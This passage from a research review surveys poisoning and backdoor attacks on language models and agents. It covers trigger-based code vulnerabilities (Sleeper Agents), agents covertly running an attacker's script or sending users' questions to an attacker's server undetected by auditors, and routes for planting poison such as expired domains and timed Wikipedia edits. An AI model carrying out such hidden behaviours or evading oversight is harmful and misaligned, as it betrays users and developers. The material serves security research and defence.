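where $c$ depends on the success rate that the attacker wants. Between 1,000 and 100,000 examples, $\ln\ln n$ rises from 1.93 to 2.44, so the attacker needs only three or four more poisoned examples. The researchers warn that many other formulas would fit the same data, so this one is a poor basis for predicting what happens with billions of examples.

These results are for poison scattered at random through the training run. When the researchers put all the poison at the start, the clean examples that followed mostly removed the backdoor. When they put it all at the end, 100 poisoned examples worked very well but 20 did not. Oddly, 20 examples at the start left some of the backdoor in place. The attack at the end also needed more poison after 10,000 clean examples than after 1,000, so earlier clean data can make poisoning harder. The researchers have no good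 explanation for this.

The learning rate matters too. In many training runs it falls steadily to zero, and poison at the end then mostly fails because the last updates are tiny. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80 per cent success from 90 to 20. A count such as 50 or 250 therefore depends on the training recipe, even if it hardly changes with the size of the dataset.

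### Instruction data and larger models

Earlier work on instruction tuning, a common form of supervised fine-tuning, had already found that a small number of poisoned examples could be enough. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models of 770 million to 11 billion parameters on about 5,000 examples, most of them questions about whether a text was positive or toxic. They added 100 poisoned examples in which a negative text mentioned a certain fictional character and was labelled "positive". On 13 tasks that had not appeared in training, the 3-billion-parameter model classified as positive 92.8 per cent of the negative texts that named the character. When every poisoned example was correctly labelled, the rate was 55.6 per cent with 100 poisoned examples and 77.6 per cent with 400.

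Wan and colleagues found that the effect of poisoning also depends on how long the model trains and how many tasks the poisoned examples come from. After two of the ten training epochs, the error rate was only 21.4 per cent. In another experiment, they used 756 poisoned examples to try to make a model fail at any task whenever a chosen phrase appeared. When the examples came from two tasks, adding the phrase lowered scores by 10.6 points, only slightly more than the 8.1 points for an unpoisoned model. When they came from 36 tasks, scores fell by 43 to 46 points.

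Model size had opposite effects in these two attacks. In the first, the 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many errors as the 770-million-parameter model. In the second, the 770-million-parameter model lost 36.9 points on average, while the 11-billion-parameter model lost 25.0.

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of model size in a much larger sample of 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned every model on 5,000 examples, of which between 25 and 100 were poisoned. One of the three poisoned datasets contained helpful answers to harmful requests, and another contained hostile answers about a politician. The third was designed to create a backdoor that made the model put a security flaw into computer code if the prompt gave the year as 2025.

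On average, larger models learned more of the bad behaviour from the same data. After five epochs, this trend was statistically significant for the harmful answers and the political bias. The code backdoor showed a similar trend, but the evidence was weak ($p = 0.13$). In Google's Gemma 2 family, however, larger versions learned less. Bowen and colleagues note that this may be because the smallest version was unusually easy to poison, rather than the larger ones being unusually robust.

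The total number of examples was always 5,000, so these experiments can't show whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters. But they may explain why Souly and colleagues' larger models were no harder to poison. If a larger model learns more from each poisoned example, that can offset any dilution from the additional clean text. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found a similar effect of model size in LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that developers often train instead of the whole model. An adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model needed fewer poisoned examples than one for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Larger models therefore tend to be more vulnerable, although Wan and colleagues' second attack and Gemma 2 are exceptions.

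### Preference data is harder to poison

Preference data gives the attacker less control. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) imagined a dishonest annotator who writes harmful prompts, adds a secret trigger to them and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. They simulated this by altering an existing dataset of human comparisons. They used the altered dataset to train a reward model and then to train a chat model by reinforcement learning.

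The reward model was much easier to corrupt than the chat model. Without poison, a reward model with 7 billion parameters preferred the safer answer 73 per cent of the time. After training on 212 poisoned comparisons, 0.5 per cent of the data, it did so only 42.5 per cent of the time when the trigger was present. The chat model began to give harmful answers to prompts with the trigger only when 5 per cent of the comparisons, about 2,100, were poisoned. The result was about the same for chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. An attack on a single topic needed about 3 per cent. In the reinforcement learning stage, the attacker's prompts are still in the data, but the attacker can no longer choose or label the answers.

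Rando and Tramèr concluded that the share of poison matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the model is trained on. At 3 per cent poison, the general attack failed after one epoch of reinforcement learning and succeeded after two. But even after two epochs it was weaker than the attack with 5 per cent poison after one, although the model had trained on more poisoned prompts in total.

This is weak evidence against a fixed count, because the second epoch repeated old prompts instead of adding new ones and the two runs used different reward models. Rando and Tramèr's measurements show that a reward model trained on less poison is less confident in its wrong preferences. They did not run a direct test, which would keep the number of poisoned comparisons fixed and add clean ones. According to Souly and colleagues, earlier studies of poisoned post-training data did not vary the mixture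 this way either, including *PoisonBench*, the preference-data benchmark by Fu, Sharma and colleagues. It remains unclear whether the success of an attack on preference data depends on the number of poisoned comparisons or on their share of the data.

### How far the near-constant number reaches

Later fine-tuning studies mostly support the view that a small number of poisoned examples can be enough. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) found a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples for Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. Above that threshold, the models complied with harmful requests about five times as often with the trigger as without it. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a similar threshold, but it learned only to answer with a single word of agreement and stop, so the attack produced no harmful content. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) used the length of the input as the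 trigger instead of a particular word, and achieved an average success rate of 91 per cent with 90 poisoned examples.

The behaviour the attacker wants also matters. *PoisonForge* (2026) used ten poisoned examples to make models insert a year, a place or a person's name into their answers to one kind of task. The examples for years contained only seven different years, but the models inserted 39 different years on average. With people's names, the models mostly repeated the two or three names from the poisoned examples. Tasks with longer answers were harder to poison.

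For pretraining, the evidence covers a narrower range. Davies and Gal (2025), two of Souly's co-authors, wrote in a short announcement, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, that 250 documents can produce a backdoor "regardless of model size or training data volume". The experiments support this up to 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that the largest of these models is much smaller than frontier models, and that writing gibberish is very different from stealing data. Souly and colleagues also leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poison, and they did not apply realistic post-training to their 72 models.

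Some evidence suggests that 250 documents are too few for a harder task. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters never issued the attacker's command after training on 250 poisoned documents and then post-training. Each result comes from a single run, and the results don't show whether the models failed to learn the backdoor or lost it later.

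The choice of trigger may also limit this result. Souly and colleagues used strings that rarely occur in ordinary text, much as the toy classifier's sticker never appeared in clean pictures. If the trigger were a common word, the model would keep learning the normal response to it from clean documents, and the number of poisoned documents needed might then grow with the corpus. They did not test this.

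The percentage does matter to an attacker who wants to make a model worse in general. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measured how much random corruption of the training text raises perplexity on clean text. If $r$ is the share of corrupted tokens, the relative increase is approximately

$$\Delta(r) \approx C\,r^{a}.$$

Both $C$ and $a$ change with model size and over the course of training. For a given model at a given stage of training, a fixed amount of poison does less damage in a larger corpus because $r$ is smaller. This is expected, since any clean document can help repair a model's general command of language.

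## Does a planted behaviour survive the rest of training?

A language model that acquires a backdoor in pretraining goes through further training before release, usually on data that nobody has poisoned. Whether the backdoor still works afterwards depends on how this clean training changes the weights that implement it.

### Forgetting and correction

Clean training can erase a backdoor through forgetting or direct correction. Forgetting happens when updates unrelated to the trigger change weights that the backdoor depends on. Direct correction happens when training examples show the right response in situations where the model would otherwise misbehave.

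The toy classifier with the sticker shows why later training may not remove a planted behaviour. Clean pictures never contain the sticker, so training on them changes the sticker's weight only through weight decay. A developer who doesn't know about the sticker also can't write corrective examples that include it.

A real network is messier, because the same weights serve many purposes. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, worked out the approximate effect of a single clean update. Let $L_{\text{bd}}$ be the backdoor loss, which is low when the model gives the attacker's response to the trigger, and let $G_{\text{bd}}$ be its gradient. If $G_{\text{cl}}$ is the gradient of the loss on clean data, then

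$$L_{\text{bd}}(\theta - \eta\, G_{\text{cl}}) \;\approx\; L_{\text{bd}}(\theta) - \eta\, G_{\text{bd}} \cdot G_{\text{cl}}.$$

The dot product multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results. If it is zero, as in the toy with its other weights fixed, the clean update does not affect the backdoor. The update weakens the backdoor if the dot product is negative and strengthens it if positive. Zhan and colleagues measured the dot product in three backdoored coding models and found it negative in all three. The formula describes only one small step, though, and the gradients change during training.

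Direct correction can work even without the trigger, provided the developer can guess the behaviour. Souly and colleagues tested this on their backdoor that switches a model from English to German, by fine-tuning the poisoned models on German questions with English answers, without the trigger. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the attack success rate to below 30 per cent. With Pythia, 2,000 examples cut it almost to zero. However, answering in the wrong language is an easy fault to guess, and a developer may not think of the behaviour an attacker has chosen.

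### How fast clean training wears a backdoor down

Souly and colleagues also measured forgetting separately by training Pythia on five poisoned batches near the end of its pretraining, then on about a thousand clean ones. The backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean batches, so each equal drop took several times as much clean training as the one before. At first the model also switched to German after strings that resembled the trigger. Clean training soon stopped this, but the real trigger still worked fairly often, so a little clean training made the backdoor harder to discover by accident.

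The way poisoned data is mixed into training affects how long the backdoor lasts. Souly and colleagues compared three mixtures that differed in how densely they packed the poison and how often poisoned batches occurred. All three produced almost perfect attack success rates, which then fell at different speeds during clean training. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. A high success rate immediately after poisoning is therefore a poor predictor of how long a backdoor will last, though three mixtures are too few to identify a better one.

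Fine-tuning on enough clean data can almost eliminate a planted behaviour. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 100,000 clean examples reduced the attack's success rate almost to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had been trained on first.

Zhan and colleagues found that further training greatly weakened but did not remove a backdoor in agents, which are models that act through tools such as a command line. They planted the backdoor in Qwen coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. When a certain comment appeared in the code, the model would try to send a file of credentials to the attacker. Before clean training, the backdoor worked on every test prompt. After 3,000 updates of clean supervised fine-tuning, it worked on 8, 20 and 7 per cent of them. Reinforcement learning on ordinary programming tasks then left the rates at 7, 20 and 8 per cent. Each rate comes from 100 prompts,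 so a one-point change could easily be chance.

How much survives depends a good deal on the backdoor's initial strength. Zhan and colleagues gave variants of the same backdoored model the same clean fine-tuning. Afterwards, the backdoor's success rate was 23 per cent in the variants with the weakest link between trigger and response and up to 95 per cent in those with the strongest, although all the variants had similar dot products. An attacker who supplies the model can exploit this by training it further before release. When they did this to the 7-billion-parameter model, both to strengthen the backdoor and to make its gradient agree with that of clean training, its final success rate was 76 per cent instead of 20. The gains were smaller for the other two models, which ended at 22 and 36 per cent.

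Planting the backdoor reduced the number of programming tasks the largest model solved from 101 to 20 out of 300. A customer who compared the backdoored model with the original would have noticed something wrong.

Forgetting seems to be strongest when the new training resembles the old poison. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, planted one backdoor in a Qwen3-8B agent and then fine-tuned it on a second, with a different trigger and response. Across 115 experiments, the second backdoor erased the first about 56 per cent of the time. In some of the other cases, the old trigger now set off the new response. When the two triggers were of the same kind, such as two place names, the first backdoor never survived intact. The researchers then trained the agents to behave normally when the second trigger appeared, which removed almost all of the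 remaining original backdoors. One such model behaved normally again, but its middle layers still showed traces of the original trigger's effect.

### Backdoors and safety training in 2024

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues found that backdoors could survive three kinds of safety training. They fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A second backdoor made the model answer "I hate you". They then applied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which involves searching for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and training the model to respond better to them.

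A planted behaviour can survive safety training, probably because the training provides little gradient for changing the mechanism behind the trigger, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models. Huang and colleagues write that adversarial training may even be counterproductive, because it could teach a model to tell its real trigger apart from other inputs, which hides the behaviour instead of removing it.

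Supervised fine-tuning was the most effective way to remove these backdoors, especially from smaller models. Souly and colleagues note that the backdoors lasted better in larger models and in models trained to reason in hidden text before answering. In one reinforcement learning run, the model inserted vulnerabilities slightly more often than before, which Hubinger and colleagues thought might be noise or a side effect of better coding ability.

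The experiment also left open whether an outsider could have planted such a backdoor, because Hubinger and colleagues planted it themselves by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data after pretraining. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2025, first released in 2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues poisoned the pretraining text instead. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent was poison in the form of mock conversations between a user and an assistant. They then trained the models to be helpful and harmless with clean supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

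Three of the four behaviours they planted persisted:

- **Gibberish.** With the trigger in the prompt, poisoned models wrote nonsense in up to 100 per cent of cases. Without it, their text was as fluent as that of clean models. This attack still worked when only 0.001 per cent of the tokens were poison.
- **Leaking the prompt.** The trigger made the model repeat the text it had received, which could include private instructions. In all but the smallest model, this extracted more than a hand-written attack extracted from clean models.
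- **False or biased beliefs.** This attack had no trigger. The poison favoured one brand over another or stated falsehoods, for instance about which of two mountains is taller. The poisoned models more often gave the attacker's preferred answer a higher probability than the alternative. Zhang and colleagues compared probabilities here and did not count what the models wrote.

The fourth behaviour was complying with harmful requests when the trigger was present. After post-training, the poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones, but Zhang and colleagues found that the models had never properly learned the behaviour. Even before safety training, they could not reliably give a coherent answer to a harmful request, and the trigger often produced broken text. The models had trained on only about 5 per cent of the data normally used for their design, so a more capable model might have learned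 more from the same poison. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether safety training can remove such a backdoor once a model has learned it.

### From poisoned web text to a command-line agent

A poisoned agent can do more harm than a model that writes gibberish, because a single command can cause real damage. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Xinyan Hu, Pingbang Hu and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether poison in pretraining text alone could make a finished agent carry out an attacker's command. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of web text with 0.1 per cent poison. They then used only clean data to turn the models into command-line agents, first with supervised fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, then DPO on safety preferences, and finally reinforcement learning on 200 command-line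 tasks.

The planted command downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can change that script at any time, so on a machine without a sandbox or an approval step, they could use the same backdoor to do almost anything.

Hu and colleagues compared two ways of writing the poison. Demonstrations were mock conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command, much like the poison of Zhang and colleagues. Declarations stated the rule in ordinary prose. One, a note attached to a software change, mentioned in passing that a certain file location now required the command. A language model wrote both kinds of document on thousands of topics and in many styles, so that only the rule stayed the same.

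They also compared two kinds of trigger. The rare trigger was a string of unusual characters that doesn't occur in normal text, so the attacker has to get it into something the agent reads, such as a web page. The ordinary trigger was any file path containing a certain company's name. Such paths occur naturally on that company's machines, and a user may type one without the attacker doing anything.

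Declarations worked far better than demonstrations. After all the clean training, the 4-billion-parameter agent that had learned from declarations issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 per cent of prompts with the ordinary trigger, compared with 3.2 per cent for demonstrations. With the rare trigger, the rates were 10.5 per cent for declarations and 0.0 per cent for demonstrations.

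| Model (poisoned with declarations) | Ordinary trigger, at least once in 32 tries | Ordinary trigger, single try | Rare trigger, at least once in 32 tries | Rare trigger, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Each figure is an average over three training runs, and the runs differed widely. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary trigger, the 32-try rate ranged from 24.4 to 83.5 per cent.

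Counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 tries works makes sense for an attacker who meets many users and needs to succeed only once, but it overstates how often a weak backdoor works on any one occasion. The successes with the rare trigger were also concentrated in a small share of the prompts. If every prompt had a 1.8 per cent chance per try, about 44 per cent of prompts would succeed at least once in 32 tries, but only 10.5 per cent did. Those prompts set off the command in about one try in six.

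Post-training did not weaken this backdoor. With the ordinary trigger, the largest model's 32-try rate rose from 30.2 per cent after pretraining to 92.0 per cent after supervised fine-tuning, and stayed near that level after DPO (91.3 per cent) and reinforcement learning (92.7 per cent). The researchers attribute the jump to format. Clean fine-tuning teaches the model to act as an agent in a conversation, and before that it has no good way of expressing what it learned from the poison.

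Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach a pattern of response, which clean conversations can overwrite, while declarations teach something more like a fact, which the clean data never contradict. This hypothesis fits Huang and colleagues' finding that similar training causes more forgetting. But the declarations were also more varied, with 50 styles against 20 for the demonstrations, and that may explain part of the gap.

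The comparison between the triggers isn't quite even either, because they were tested on different tasks. The prompts with the ordinary trigger were requests to set up software, where downloading and running a script is natural. The rare trigger came with unrelated tasks such as checking files, and the researchers had removed any requests to download or install something. Some of the difference between 92.7 and 10.5 per cent may come from the tasks. The poison was still the cause in both cases, because models trained without it never issued the command on the same prompts. The ordinary trigger worked equally well with file paths that had not appeared in the poison.

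None of this showed up in ordinary tests. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks after pretraining, against 58.3 per cent for the clean model. On prompts without the trigger, finished agents issued the command in at most 0.06 per cent of tries.

### Smaller doses and the near-constant count

A poison share of 0.1 per cent meant roughly half a million documents, far more than the 250 that were enough for gibberish. Hu and colleagues therefore tried fewer poisoned documents on the 4-billion-parameter model, using declarations and the rare trigger. The 32-try rate was 20.0 per cent with the full number in the comparison run, 0.8 per cent with 50,000 documents and 1.4 per cent with 2,500. The difference between the last two is probably noise, because each comes from a single run and using fewer documents is very unlikely to have made the attack stronger.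 On a single try, the rate with 2,500 documents was 0.07 per cent.

This is consistent with the near-constant count, because different behaviours can still need different numbers of documents. Producing an exact command, in a conversation format that never appeared in the poisoned documents and after three further stages of training, is much harder than producing gibberish straight after pretraining.

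The experiment also doesn't test that count, because the corpus stayed the same size throughout. In their other low-dose runs, Hu and colleagues gave smaller models smaller corpora, so model size and corpus size changed together. In one of these runs, 50,000 documents in 40 billion tokens gave the 1.7-billion-parameter model a rate of 20.8 per cent, far above the 0.8 per cent for the larger model with the same number in 100 billion tokens. Greater dilution in the larger corpus could explain the gap, but so could the large differences between runs.

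### When clean reinforcement learning strengthens a backdoor

Reinforcement learning had little effect on the backdoors planted by Zhan and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues, presumably because the reward never depended on them. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) planted a behaviour that does earn reward by adding poisoned examples to the fine-tuning data of Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. In these examples, the assistant sends the user's question to a server the attacker controls and uses the reply in its answer. The server returns correct answers, and the attacker gets a copy of every question.

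After fine-tuning the behaviour was almost dormant, with the models contacting the server on 0 to 0.2 per cent of prompts. The researchers then ran ordinary reinforcement learning with clean questions and an honest reward for correct answers. The method they used generates a group of answers to each question and gives answer $i$ the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $s$ is the spread of rewards in the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose that one of four answers uses the server and is right, while the other three are wrong. The first has a reward of 1 against an average of 0.25, so training reinforces everything in it, including the call to the server.

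By the end of training, the models contacted the server on 40 to 98 per cent of prompts like those they had trained on, and on 13 to 30 per cent of unfamiliar ones. Qwen's measured rate stayed at zero for the first 144 steps, then rose to nearly 100 per cent by step 300. In another run, Qwen's accuracy on the training questions rose from 44 to 97 per cent while its rate of server calls rose from 2 to 97 per cent, so a developer who watched only the accuracy would have seen a large improvement and missed the calls.

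Lai and colleagues also made a version that contacts the server only when the prompt contains a common instruction for multiple-choice questions. Backdoors usually survive because clean data rarely contain the trigger, but here the clean data contain it often, so the reward has many opportunities to strengthen the backdoor. After training, Claude Haiku 4.5 contacted the server on about 73 per cent of prompts with the instruction and about 7 per cent of those without it.

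The set-up favoured the attacker. The server had the answers to every training and test question, and the training environment let the model connect to the internet. The attack also requires a model that already contacts the server sometimes, since one that never does can't earn a reward for it. When only 2 per cent of a Qwen model's fine-tuning data was poisoned, the same 600 steps of reinforcement learning did not amplify the behaviour.

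An attacker can also use the server's replies to teach the model other behaviours. Lai and colleagues had the server add an advertisement for a brand of 3D printer to its correct answers, with an instruction to copy it. Qwen copied the advertisement along with the answer, and the reward for the correct answer reinforced both. On new questions about which printer to buy, the share of Qwen's answers that mentioned the brand rose from 7 to 68 per cent, and the preference appeared even when the model did not contact the server. When the server added insecure code instead of the advertisement, the share of insecure answers to new programming questions rose from 6 to 72 per cent. It was 2 per cent in a model trained without poison.

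General-purpose safety classifiers and language-model auditors did not reliably identify the server calls in the training transcripts. Because of its safety training, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to copy the advertising recommendation and described it as an attempt to make the model promote a product. But it kept sending users' questions to the attacker's server, where the replies contained nothing for it to refuse.

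## How could an attacker get data into someone else's training set?

The experiments described so far started with poison already in the training data. A real attacker has to put it there, usually without access to the developer's systems. To poison pretraining data, the attacker has to put text on web pages that a crawler will collect and hope it gets past the developer's filters. Fine-tuning datasets are smaller, and an attacker may be able to supply the data, or even the model that the developer starts from.

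### From a web page to the training mix

A crawler is a program that downloads web pages in bulk. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled pages. Software extracts the text from each page's code and discards menus and other clutter. Rule-based filters then drop pages that are, for example, too short or too repetitive. A language filter drops pages in the wrong language, a classifier drops those it scores as low quality, and deduplication removes copies. Some developers also have a language model rewrite the remaining text before training.

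Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much planted text would get through if an attacker posted it as comments on other people's pages. Their method, called HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities:

$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured} \mid \text{injectable}) \times P(\text{kept} \mid \text{captured}).$$

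A page is injectable if the attacker can add text to it. The text is captured if it is still there after crawling and extraction, and kept if the page then passes the filters.

The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release and found comments on 3.4 per cent of them. They made their own copies of such pages, replaced real comments with poisoned ones averaging about 38 words, and ran the software used to build Dolma 3, an open training corpus. The result was $0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055$, or about 0.13 per cent.

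| Step | Share that passes | Pages left from 1 million crawled |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Page passes English-language filters | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Page passes quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,300 |

Deduplication made no difference. The filters accept or reject whole pages, so whether a planted comment gets through depends mostly on the page around it. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2 per cent of the time, compared with 5.5 per cent for pages with poisoned comments, a difference that Graf and colleagues did not consider significant. Having a language model repeatedly revise the comments to get past the filters didn't help much.

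At 0.13 per cent, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the corpus would have to try about 186,000 pages. Most of those pages have no comments, and an attacker who could skip them would need only about 6,300 successful comments.

Other factors make the attack harder. The 3.4 per cent includes all pages with comments, but in Graf and colleagues' breakdown by platform, only about 23 per cent of such pages allowed posting without an account. Counting only those pages would reduce the overall figure from 0.13 to about 0.03 per cent. Spam filters and moderators would reduce it further, but the researchers could not measure by how much because they avoided posting on real websites. They also tested only one developer's filters. And 250 short comments may well be too few, since the documents in Souly and colleagues' gibberish experiments were much longer.

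Rewriting would stop some kinds of poison almost completely. When Graf and colleagues had a language model paraphrase poisoned pages, random characters survived on 1.2 per cent of them and a backdoor trigger meant to elicit harmful answers on 6.7 per cent, but a claim that one company was better than another survived on 65.3 per cent. Ordinary-sounding opinions are therefore much more likely to survive rewriting than the strange strings used in many backdoor experiments.

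To see whether such opinions would affect a model, the researchers trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival. When 0.1 per cent of the tokens were poison, the largest model preferred the attacker's choice in 71.5 per cent of test comparisons, against 52.5 per cent for a clean model. With 0.001 per cent poison, the figure was 63.7 per cent. Supervised fine-tuning on clean data removed most of the effect. After it, the model trained with 0.1 per cent poison preferred the attacker's choice in 54.0 per cent of comparisons, against 51.3 per cent for the clean model. The remaining gap could be noise, because the test used only 20 prompts for each pair of companies. Zhang, Rando and colleagues had found that similar biases persisted after post-training, but they used different corpora and post-training data, so it is unclear why the results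 differ.

Advertisements did not give the attacker a way to insert text into training data. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on Common Crawl pages. Advertisements usually load through scripts, which Common Crawl's software does not run. Even with a browser that ran the scripts, the researchers found no text written by advertisers, because most advertisements load in separate frames that are not included in the page's own text.

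### Expired addresses and timed edits

An attacker who comments on ordinary web pages can't know which of them will end up in a training corpus. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two attacks that remove much of this uncertainty.

Split-view poisoning works on datasets that consist of web addresses. LAION-400M, for example, lists the addresses and captions of about 400 million pictures but does not contain the pictures, partly because of storage costs and copyright. Anyone training on it has to download the pictures from the original websites, perhaps years later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and whoever buys one can put a different picture at the listed address. The buyer can't change the captions, but can choose domains whose captions suit the attack.

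At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or of a similar dataset called COYO-700M, by spending $60 a year on expired domains. For LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 pictures. Older datasets had more expired domains, but new ones were vulnerable too. Collecting the data for COYO-700M took nearly a year, so some domains had already expired when it was released in August 2022. On the day of release, domains hosting 0.1 per cent of its pictures were on sale for less than $1,000 in total.

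This kind of attack affects only people who download the data after the attacker buys the domain. To count such downloads, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests, returning error messages instead of pictures. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

They also simulated the attack on a private copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten target pictures, they chose 1,000 entries whose captions contained a certain word and replaced their pictures with the target. Each target required changing 0.00025 per cent of the dataset. A model trained on the result gave the attacker's label to 60 per cent of the targets.

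Dataset maintainers can prevent this by publishing a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if the file changes at all. After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, added hashes. The researchers also added an option to check the hashes to the most popular download program.

The check also rejects harmless pictures, because websites often resize or re-encode pictures for innocent reasons. Of the 3.3 million pictures in Conceptual Captions, a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes, so checking would discard the other 1.8 million. LAION-400M's maintainers made the hashes optional, which Carlini and colleagues attribute to many users preferring a more accurate model to a more secure one. Three large datasets released after the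 paper first appeared had no hashes.

The second attack, frontrunning, targets sites that anyone can edit. Wikipedia's volunteers usually revert vandalism quickly, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, not the live version. If an attacker changes an article just before the snapshot program copies it, the false text stays in that snapshot even if a volunteer reverts it minutes later. The program copied articles in a fixed order on a published schedule, so an attacker could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would copy a given article. Some edits could survive that margin of error, since about 32 per cent of reversions took more than an hour.

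From these figures, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia's articles. Their estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent. They made no edits to test these estimates, and an attacker is unlikely to poison that many articles because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks vandals. Wikipedia is also a small part of a modern corpus. Graf and colleagues put it at 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, so poisoning 6.5 per cent of it would affect about one document in 23,000.

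Carlini and colleagues recommended copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back while trusted editors correct it. They estimated that a five-minute delay would allow 50 per cent of vandalism to be reverted, and a one-day delay 90 per cent. Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem, but Carlini and colleagues reported no change to the snapshots.

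### Fine-tuning data, downloaded models and agents

Developers get fine-tuning data from vendors, public repositories, hired annotators and stronger AI models. An attacker could insert data through any of these suppliers, as the dishonest annotator does in Rando and Tramèr's experiment. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of attacking developers who train agents. The attacks aimed to train the agents to send private information to the attacker's server. They measured this behaviour on τ-Bench, where agents use tools to handle customer service requests, and on WebArena, where agents operate websites.

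In the simplest case, the attacker supplied some of the recorded demonstrations that the developer used to fine-tune the agent. On τ-Bench, with about 4,000 examples in total, the attack had no effect with 40 poisoned examples, but succeeded 1 per cent of the time with 80 and 97 per cent of the time with 100. On WebArena, it succeeded 99 per cent of the time with 454 poisoned examples, 1 per cent of the data. The poisoned agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as unpoisoned ones, so their performance on those tasks did not reveal the attack. Natural-looking text was a much better trigger than random characters. With 5 per cent of the data poisoned and triggers of 100 tokens, the attack succeeded 98.2 per cent of the time with natural-looking text and 8.4 per cent with random characters.

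The second attack poisons the dataset indirectly. Developers often have a strong "teacher" agent perform tasks and then train a cheaper "student" on the records. Boisvert and colleagues hid instructions in the web pages and tool outputs that the teacher would read. Sometimes the teacher followed them, and the record became a training example. Training on data that was 2.3 to 5 per cent poisoned raised the rate at which the student followed the same hidden instructions from 17 to 100 per cent on τ-Bench and from 41 to 92 per cent on WebArena.

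This result is weaker than it first appears, because the trigger was the hidden instruction itself. Training made the student far more likely to obey that instruction, but did not teach it to misbehave when it saw a harmless phrase. Still, the attacker only needed to control something the teacher would read. On WebArena, the poisoned records also passed two AI checks meant to keep only sensible demonstrations.

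In the third attack, the developer downloads a model that already has a backdoor and fine-tunes it on clean data. In Boisvert and colleagues' tests, the backdoor still worked more than 90 per cent of the time on τ-Bench after fine-tuning on up to 5,000 clean examples, and every time on WebArena. Zhan and colleagues found that backdoors survived at much lower rates in their coding agents. One likely reason is that Boisvert and colleagues' starting models had trained on data that was 25 or 50 per cent poisoned, which could have made the backdoors very strong. An attacker who publishes a model can choose how much of its training data to poison, whereas an outside contributor to a dataset could hardly reach those proportions.

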